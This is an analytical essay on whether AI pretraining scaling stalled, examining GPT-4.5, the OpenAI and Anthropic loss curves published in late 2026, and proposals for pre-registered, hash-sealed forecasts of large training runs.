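The third claim was already hard to defend in November 2024. In the interview that Anthropic offered as its reply, Amodei pointed to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. The best score had risen from 3 or 4 percent to about 50 percent in ten months. Much of the industry had also shifted its hopes to reasoning models such as o1, which improve by using more computation on each answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told an audience that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow case, but companies had good reason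 to put additional money into reasoning even if pretraining still worked as predicted.

### OpenAI releases Orion as GPT-4.5

On February 12, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and that it would be the company's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning. Fortune (2025) interpreted his plans as an admission that scaling up pretraining no longer improved performance enough. Altman had said that future models would combine pretraining with reasoning, but he had not said that pretraining was falling short. Combining the two would make sense if pretraining had disappointed OpenAI, but also if reasoning was a cheaper way to get similar gains.

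The model came out on February 27. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it, because OpenAI was short of computing capacity, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI charged developers 30 times the GPT-4o price for input and 15 times for output. Altman warned that the model would not lead on benchmarks. OpenAI's paper on the model originally said it was not a frontier model, but the company soon removed that sentence.

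The release of GPT-4.5 confirmed much of what anonymous employees had said. Bloomberg's source had expected it in early 2025, and The Information's source had said that Orion was weak at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a popular name for the October version of 3.5 Sonnet) and saw this as "a big disaster".

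OpenAI gave its own account in April, in a recorded conversation between Altman and three people who had worked on the model. They said they had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and had succeeded, as measured by effective compute. Effective compute here is the amount of compute OpenAI would have needed to get the same result with its GPT-4 methods. A model can meet this target and still seem like a small step to users, because a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss only slightly.

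According to the summary in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out data, including OpenAI's internal code, because public benchmarks contain many questions that models have already seen in training. The team said it had carefully kept the internal code out of the training data. SemiAnalysis reported that some of that code had come from public sources and that the model had memorized it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI discovered the overlap during the run and removed the affected files from its test, but OpenAI has not published the details.

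The team also described a rare bug in a basic function for adding up numbers. It caused errors without stopping the run, and engineers took a long time to trace them. But the team saw data as the main limit. They said OpenAI was no longer "compute constrained" on its best models, and estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn the same things. They expected future progress to come from many improvements of 10 or 20 percent in how much a model learns from each token.

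This is the best evidence for a version of the second claim, because it comes from named people who had seen the run. They said that OpenAI could no longer increase good data as fast as compute, not that the scaling law had failed. The weak claim assumes that data and compute both grow. But they worked for the company and did not publish the loss they had forecast or the loss they got.

### OpenAI's next runs and Gemini 3

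GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and many people took this as further proof that scaling was over. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, disagreed. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports his view that reasoning would define 2025 while pretraining hit diminishing returns. He later wrote that pretraining was not dead, but on hold until reasoning reached the same "log-linear returns", meaning that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. These statements are consistent, since scaling laws predict diminishing returns.

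In a claim that spread widely in November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that GPT-4o, from May 2024, was the last new frontier model that OpenAI had both pretrained successfully at full scale and released widely. The qualifications matter because OpenAI had also completed GPT-4.5, which Patel and colleagues presumably left out because it was expensive and short-lived (OpenAI withdrew it from developers in July 2025). The pattern they describe could therefore reflect failed runs, finished models that were too costly to sell, or a decision to use the compute for reasoning instead.

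They gave no evidence for it in the article, which was about the strengths of Google's chips, and their firm sells chip industry research to investors. But other sources gave it some support. Outsiders tested how much various OpenAI models knew about events in each month, and the results suggested that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from the same base model. In December, The Information reported that OpenAI had been working through problems with a new pretraining effort, code-named Shallotpeat, and was using the lessons in another model, Garlic.

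These reports were about one company, and Google's experience suggested that the difficulty was not general. About a year before Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, Bloomberg's sources had said that a Gemini model was disappointing the company. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited Gemini 3's improvement to better pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". Palazzolo, who had been one of the reporters on the original Orion story, described Gemini 3 in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* as a breakthrough that had put new pressure on Altman.

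Gemini 3 is good evidence against the idea that every lab had reached the same limit. It is weaker evidence that scale still brings large gains, because Google did not say how much compute it had used or how far the loss had fallen. Better data or better training methods could have produced the improvement.

Sutskever had not changed his mind a week after the release. He told Dwarkesh that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). A year earlier, he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but he now counted most of that decade as an age of research. These labels are too vague to test, and neither he nor Vinyals offered a loss curve.

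## What did the loss curves published in late 2026 show?

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, and Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. OpenAI's base models barely improved between early 2023 and late 2025, much as the plateau reports had suggested, but improved quickly in 2026. Neither curve shows how much of the improvement came from scale.

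### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. He wrote that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that agreeing on safety measures was more urgent.

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text, which came from its own code. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others are from 机器之心:

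| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, the losses didn't begin to improve again until GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

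Some of the models in the flat stretch probably came from the same pretraining run. Outside tests had already suggested that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared a base model, and the identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that those two did as well. If so, much of the flat stretch reflects one successful run that OpenAI kept reusing, rather than a series of larger runs that failed to lower the loss.

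### How sharp was the turn in 2026?

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR released an analysis of them, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. This kind of fit usually tries many dates for the break and keeps the one with the smallest total error. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break, in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's unreleased model. According to 机器之心, METR put the speedup at roughly 4 to 10 times. The range is wide because few models came after the break.

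The loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months at the later rate, a drop that would take more than five years at the earlier rate.

However, the earlier rate averages two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. OpenAI's loss therefore seems to fall in steps, when a new base model arrives, and a straight line through a few steps can be steep or shallow depending on where it starts. Release dates also distort the rate somewhat, because a company can hold a finished model for months. If OpenAI released its 2026 models sooner after training than its earlier ones, the recent fall would look faster than it was.

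### A lasting acceleration or a backlog?

One possible cause of the turn is that AI models now help to develop their successors. If so, the loss might keep falling quickly, since each better model would speed up work on the next. But Pachocki seems to expect most of this effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes his view that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

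A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements they could not yet use in a large run. In early 2026 the company solved its pretraining problems and applied the improvements all at once. It had also bought many more chips by then, so it could follow with several larger runs in quick succession.

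Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra's base model. That is enough time for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the best so far and criticizes METR for omitting it.

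The flat stretch in OpenAI's own data now supports both Brockman's account and the story of two failed years. Before that, Brockman's account came from someone with an interest in making a new model sound important, and the story came largely from SemiAnalysis. The turn is also less dramatic because it included a backlog of earlier progress. The loss fell by about 0.15 in the three years and eight months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of 0.04 a year. On this reading, OpenAI progressed at roughly that rate all along, but the progress became visible only at the end.

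The two explanations imply different losses for November 2027. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it will be about 0.58. If the rate of decline returns to 0.04 a year, it will be about 0.69. A few more months of rapid progress would fit either explanation, because a backlog takes time to use up, but a full year of it would be hard to explain by a backlog.

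### Could the shape be an artifact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out dataset is small. This makes each loss less precise, but probably not by enough to explain the fall of more than 0.1 in 2026. If the set contains 100,000 tokens and the loss on each token varies with a standard deviation of 2, the random error in one model's loss is about 2/√100,000, or 0.006. Tokens in the same file resemble each other, which makes the true error larger, but every model is tested on the same tokens, which makes comparisons between models more precise. An error of this size could not produce the fall in 2026, though it could easily produce the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3.

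OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some readers worry that the curve doesn't correct for this. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's total surprise is 910, so its loss is 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a new model could cut the total surprise by 5 percent, to 864.5, and its loss would still be 0.91. An uncorrected change could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The earlier change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

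Ord's more serious objection is about the choice of text. Developers now train their models more heavily on code, so a model can improve at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at anything else. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of losses for a similar reason. The age of the text could matter too, because OpenAI used its current evaluation dataset for every model, and recent code may rely on programming tools that were absent from the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

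Open-weight models provide some evidence against this objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted for differences between the models' tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and the study's main result was nearly the same whichever kind Ivanov used.

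This makes it less likely that the whole turn in 2026 comes from training on more code. But each of Ivanov's three collections combined three datasets, and the losses on single datasets did not always agree as closely. OpenAI used only one dataset, taken from a single company's code. A second curve measured on ordinary prose would be the simplest way to settle the question.

### Anthropic's curve

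*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's losses in direct response to Pachocki's. A month earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, as strongly suspecting that the unredacted version contained Anthropic's losses, though Calvin had no inside information. OpenAI's disclosure probably made Anthropic more willing to publish, because once one company has published its losses, people are more likely to take a rival's silence as a sign of bad results.

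机器之心 lists these figures from Anthropic's curve, though it dates Fable 5.2 to September. Anthropic released that model on November 9, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the table uses that date:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
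| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, because each lab used its own text and its own units. Anthropic's losses look far lower than OpenAI's, but units alone can make a large difference. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as 0.225 per character.

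The shapes of the curves are also only roughly comparable, because each dataset has its own lowest achievable loss. A 10 percent fall could be most of the possible improvement on one dataset and a small part of it on another.

机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as becoming clearly steeper in 2026, but much of that impression comes from the three unreleased models. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.022 a year, almost the same as the average since Claude 1. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, nearly twice as fast.

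Adding unreleased models only at the end of a curve makes it look too steep, because they are plotted at dates soon after training, while older models are plotted at their release dates. Anthropic's unreleased August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which the company released three months later. METR avoided this problem with OpenAI's data by leaving the unreleased model out of its fit.

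The largest drop in Anthropic's list, 0.029, came between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, which were 14 months apart. Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have stayed flat for a period and then dropped by a large amount.

### Lower loss and higher capability

Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His article also shows how badly it can predict the abilities of a finished model. To measure those, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The losses and scores below are from 机器之心:

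| Model | Loss, on the lab's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
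| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the publicly available configuration, so small differences between the two companies' results mean little.

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which can't affect the base model's loss. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained more than 10 points in the same way. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. The unreleased Claude model from August also has a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5, by a small margin.

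Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. This is reasonable if the lab does its post-training competently. It also explains why GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence against scaling than it first appears. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison than o3, because neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had built-in reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. The lower loss apparently did make the model more capable, but OpenAI got twice that gain by applying reinforcement learning to a base model with GPT-4o's loss.

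Ivanov estimated how much open models improve without a fall in loss, using a formula that predicts each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any fall in loss. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, and the sample is small, with 19 models over 18 months.

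According to 机器之心, METR found that the rise in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Reinforcement learning may have been adding less than before, with better pretraining partly making up for it. The loss on OpenAI's code may also overstate how much the base models improved in general, as Ord suspects.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki observed that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He made the first connection after seeing the results, and he doesn't specify which capabilities he expects at the lower loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same weakness in the strong scaling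 claim. Outsiders could test Pachocki's expectation if he named unsolved problems and a loss at which a model should solve them.

### Were the plateau reports right?

The 2024 reports were largely right about OpenAI. They mainly claimed that Orion, later named GPT-4.5, had improved less than the company hoped. Bloomberg's sources compared its improvement with the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That earlier step lowered the loss by about 0.08, and GPT-4.5 lowered it by a further 0.034, less than half as much.

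For the four- to seventeenfold increase in compute between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a fall in loss of 0.02 to 0.03, slightly less than the actual fall. The match may be partly luck, since the formula comes from small models and different text. OpenAI had also improved its methods since GPT-4, and SemiAnalysis reported that some of OpenAI's code may have leaked into GPT-4.5's training data, both of which could also have lowered the loss. Still, GPT-4.5 is the only large run in the flat stretch whose loss outsiders know, and its result looks more like an ordinary effect of modest scaling than a failure of the scaling law.

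The curve also supports SemiAnalysis's November 2025 claim that GPT-4o was the last new frontier model OpenAI had successfully pretrained at full scale and released widely. GPT-5.2 came out after that claim and had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The data don't show whether OpenAI had failed to train better base models or had chosen to use its compute for reasoning instead.

Raschka thinks the curve confirms what he had been saying since 2025, that pretraining is not plateauing. The 2026 figures support him, but for 2025 OpenAI's curve supports his opponents more, because the company's main models had hardly improved by this measure since GPT-4.

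The claim that pretraining gains were shrinking across the industry is harder to judge. Anthropic's loss was flat from June 2024 to February 2025, and the reports appeared during that period. But all three models in that period were versions of Sonnet, possibly with the same base, and 机器之心 lists no figure for Claude 3.5 Opus, which Bloomberg's sources had called disappointing. Google has published no curve. At most, two companies slowed temporarily at about the same time, and both had much lower losses by the end of 2026.

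Forecasts of a general end to AI progress were wrong. Capability began to improve faster at almost the same time as people were announcing a slowdown. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that the best scores on the capability index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The speedup came from OpenAI's reasoning models, while Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled only in late 2025.

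Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models on most of the measures it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

In 2024 and 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining had stalled, and he was right, at least about OpenAI, which he had recently left. The fall in loss in 2026 could be evidence for or against his larger claim that an age of research had replaced the age of scaling. He was wrong if OpenAI's progress came mostly from larger runs, but closer to the truth than his critics if it came mostly from two years of accumulated research.

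### Why the curves don't test a scaling law

A scaling law predicts loss from compute, but both curves show loss over time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute data, even a long flat stretch is ambiguous. The law predicts roughly the same loss each time if OpenAI used about the same amount of compute for each new base model, but if it used ten times as much and the loss did not move, that would be strong evidence against the law.

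The recent fall is just as ambiguous. Suppose the loss follows a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.05. A fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 then requires (0.904/0.761)^(1/0.05), or about 31 times as much compute. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10, the same fall requires (0.404/0.261)^(1/0.10), or about 79 times as much. If OpenAI used 31 times as much compute, the extra compute accounts for the whole fall under the first formula. If it used only three times as much, better data and algorithms account for most of the fall under either formula. Outsiders know neither the compute nor the constants, so they can't tell how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better methods.

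The little Anthropic has disclosed about its compute makes its curve look even less like a test of scale. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains in capability. If loss falls while compute stays about the same, the curve does not show what more compute would do.

Each lab also chose which models to include. For example, the Wall Street Journal's sources described at least two large training runs for Orion, but GPT-4.5 is a single point on the curve. Leaving out a failed run has little effect on a chart of progress over time, because the best models define the trend, but it matters a great deal when testing a scaling law. If a run in 2024 had used ten times GPT-4's compute and ended at a loss of 0.91, and engineers could find no bug to explain it, it would have been the most important result on the chart.

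The labs also chose when to publish. If OpenAI had released its curve in December 2025, readers would have seen almost three years with little progress, and many would have taken it as proof that pretraining had stalled. The company published after its loss had fallen sharply. Pachocki deserves credit for including the flat years, which are more believable because they were unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI disclosed the stall only after it ended, and a lab whose loss is flat today has much less reason to publish its curve.

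## What disclosure would allow a real test, and what would it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves voluntarily, and no law requires them to do so again. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that what a company discloses depends mainly on how much it chooses to value transparency. Recent laws have changed this for safety practices, but they do little to help anyone test a scaling claim.

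### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41, down 17 points from the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 40 and finds that companies are most opaque about their training data and training compute, the quantities a scaling law needs to predict loss.

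IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size. DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights but scored 32 and 26, so releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about how a company made its model. The average fell partly because the index's researchers made the test harder by changing the indicators and raising the standard for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. All nine that appeared in both years prepared their own reports in 2024, but two of them, including Anthropic, didn't in 2025.

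METR's *Notes* list a guide for lab staff to four sets of rules on frontier AI: the European Union's code of practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of them requires a lab to publish the numbers that a test of scaling needs:

| Rules | Training compute | Loss | Abandoned runs | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Yes, in documents for regulators | No | Sometimes a notice before the run ends, but no report on the result | A summary of the training data, and a list of models classed as a systemic risk |
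| California's SB 53 | Only as a threshold | No | No | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | No published figure | No | No | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No published figure | No | No | Safety frameworks |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the disclosure a real test would need. It requires companies to record the compute used to train a general-purpose model and to give regulators the figure on request. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs in advance, so regulators can hear about a run before it finishes. But the notice contains no forecast, and the company doesn't have to report afterward how the run went.

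California's law has applied since January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened registration, but the register lists developers, not training runs. The Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor already inside a lab could also check the lab's forecasts against its results, though the law appears not to require this.

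Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high, because most of the company's 2026 models fell below it. According to IT之家, he believes that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

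His case is strong for safety rules, and a lower threshold would also help test scaling claims, since it would bring in more runs over a wider range of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute thresholds made sense because regulators could track chips and energy, and because scaling laws roughly predicted what a run of a given size would produce. The thresholds therefore rest on scaling claims, yet none of the current laws makes public the data needed to check whether those claims still hold.

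### What a sufficient disclosure would contain

A lab would have to disclose six things for outsiders to test both the weak and the strong scaling claim.

| What the lab discloses | Which claim it tests |
|---|---|
| An entry in a register, opened before each large run | Both, by showing how many attempts there were |
| A sealed forecast of loss and capability | Weak claim (loss) and strong claim (capability) |
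| Training compute, counted by a stated method | Both |
| Loss on a shared held-out set | Weak claim |
| Capability scores before and after post-training | Strong claim |
| The outcome of every registered run | Both |

Before starting any pretraining run above 10^25 FLOP, a lab would enter the start date and planned compute in a public register. Such a run costs about $22 million at the chip prices used earlier, so the expense of filing would be trivial. To keep labs from splitting one large run into several small ones, the threshold should count all the training a model has inherited from earlier versions. Even if the register only listed runs, outsiders would know that a result existed once a run was due to end, so they could infer more from a lab's silence. With Orion, the public learned only from anonymous sources that OpenAI had made at least two large runs.

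A lab can prove that it made a forecast before a run without revealing it until afterward. It publishes the hash of a file containing the forecast, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the file, and changing a single digit in the file would produce a different hash. After the run, the lab releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that it matches. The file should include some random characters so that a rival can't identify the forecast by hashing likely guesses. The register should also accept only one hash per run, so that a lab can't submit several forecasts and release only the most accurate one.

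The file needs the fitted formula, an error band and the results of the small runs behind the fit. With those results, others could find the kinds of mistakes that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the Chinchilla formula, without having to recover the data from a chart.

Suppose a lab takes a base model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, trains it further with 2 × 10^25, and spends 3 × 10^25 on having a larger model write some of the new training text. The lab could report its compute as 2, 7 or 10 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on whether it counts only the further training, adds the base model, or also adds the text generation. The European Commission's guidelines already offer a usable method for counting compute, which includes post-training and the generation of synthetic data. A lab could report each part separately so that readers could calculate the total they needed.

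A test that compares models' loss on shared text would need more than one dataset. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public benchmark that measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code, and found that models trained only on general web pages did unusually badly on many of them. A new version would need unpublished text written after the models' training data was collected, so that no lab could have trained on it. It would also need to report loss per character, because models use different tokenizers.

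Comparisons between labs would still be rough because the labs' training data differ, which is also why Patel and Han did not compare losses. This problem matters much less when a lab forecasts its own large run from small runs that used the same data mixture. Mowshowitz would also at first accept figures that can't be compared across labs, because he cares most about how each lab's own models change over time.

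**Scores before and after post-training.** A finished model's score is weak evidence about the effect of scale, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. But a base model often performs badly because it doesn't follow instructions. One solution is to give every base model the same modest post-training, using a recipe fixed in advance, and test it before the lab applies its own methods. The capability forecast would apply to this standard version. The forecasting method of Krajewski and colleagues works for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, so the lab should also file that ratio.

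**Outcomes.** For every entry, the lab would report the final loss. If it abandoned the run, it would report the last loss before stopping, with the date and the reason. No company would keep disclosing this voluntarily for long, and the other five items are much less useful without it.

METR has also asked for more data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as hoping that other companies will follow OpenAI in publishing their losses, and Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help explain the acceleration in OpenAI's curve. The most important information missing from the published curves is the compute used for each point. It would also help to know when each run ended and which models share a base. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little by publishing all of this for their older models.

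### A worked example, from forecast to verdict

Suppose a lab registers a run of 10^26 FLOP. It has trained smaller models on the same mixture of data, with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, and their losses on the shared text fit this formula:

L(C) = 1.00 + 1.00 × (C/10^21)^(-0.08)

At 10^26 FLOP, C/10^21 is 10^5, so the forecast is 1.00 + 10^(-0.40), or 1.398. When the lab has extrapolated this far before, its errors have had a standard deviation of about 0.010, so it sets the error band at two standard deviations on either side, from 1.378 to 1.418.

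The sealed file must also define a plateau, because a lab could otherwise pass any test by making its forecast band wide enough. This lab defines a plateau as half the forecast improvement or less between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.575 at 10^24 FLOP, so the forecast improvement is 0.177. Half that improvement would leave the loss at 1.487, well outside the lab's band. A band of ±0.10 would have included that loss, and the register should reject any forecast whose band includes a plateau.

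| Final loss | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 1.378 | Missed, because the run did better than forecast |
| 1.378 to 1.418 | Met |
| 1.418 to 1.487 | Missed |
| 1.487 or above | Missed, with a plateau by the lab's own definition |

A result below the band is good news for the lab, but it still counts as a miss. Either the formula was wrong, or something other than scale lowered the loss, such as test text in the training data.

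Crashes need their own rule, because otherwise a lab could stop any run that was going badly and blame the hardware. The lab may restart from a checkpoint as often as it likes, as long as it logs each restart and lists the wasted compute separately. If it abandons the run, the run counts as "no result" only when a hardware or software failure ended it and the loss was on track at the time. If the loss was already above its band, the run counts as a miss. The forecast therefore has to cover the whole run, perhaps with a value at every tenth of the way through. The final formula can't supply those intermediate values, because the loss partway through a run is higher than that of a finished model with the same compute.

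After a miss, the lab has 90 days to look for a fault. A bug or a bad batch of data excuses the miss only if the lab reruns the affected part without it and the loss returns to the band. If that is too expensive, the lab can instead introduce the same fault into a small run and show that it does comparable damage. If the lab does neither, the miss counts as unexplained.

The lab then starts the run, but a network failure stops it 40 percent of the way through. The lab restarts from a checkpoint and logs 2 × 10^24 FLOP as wasted. The final loss of 1.411 meets the forecast, so the weak claim has passed a test over a hundredfold increase in compute.

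The lab had also forecast that, after the standard post-training, the model would score 150 on a capability index, give or take 3 points. Its predecessor had scored 140 after the same post-training. The new model scores 145, a gain of 5 points instead of the expected 10, so the capability forecast has failed and the result counts against the strong claim. The lab then applies its own reinforcement learning, which raises the score to 163, and announces that score. Customers get an excellent model, but without the standard test nobody outside the lab would have known that scale had contributed less than the lab predicted.

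If the loss had instead been 1.440, it would have missed the forecast by 0.042. Even a miss that small would matter, because the forecast curve reaches 1.440 at only about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The lab would have paid $225 million for an improvement that should have cost about $65 million according to its formula.

A verdict like this is much stronger evidence than a rumor. In the earlier example, a leak raised the chance that the scaling law had broken from 10 to only 17 percent. Under the same assumptions, meeting the forecast would lower that chance to 1.5 percent, and an unexplained miss would raise it to 67 percent.

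### What registration did in medicine

Researchers who run large clinical trials in the United States now register them publicly and name the main outcome in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied what happened as this became normal. Their sample was 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

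| Trials published | Number | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

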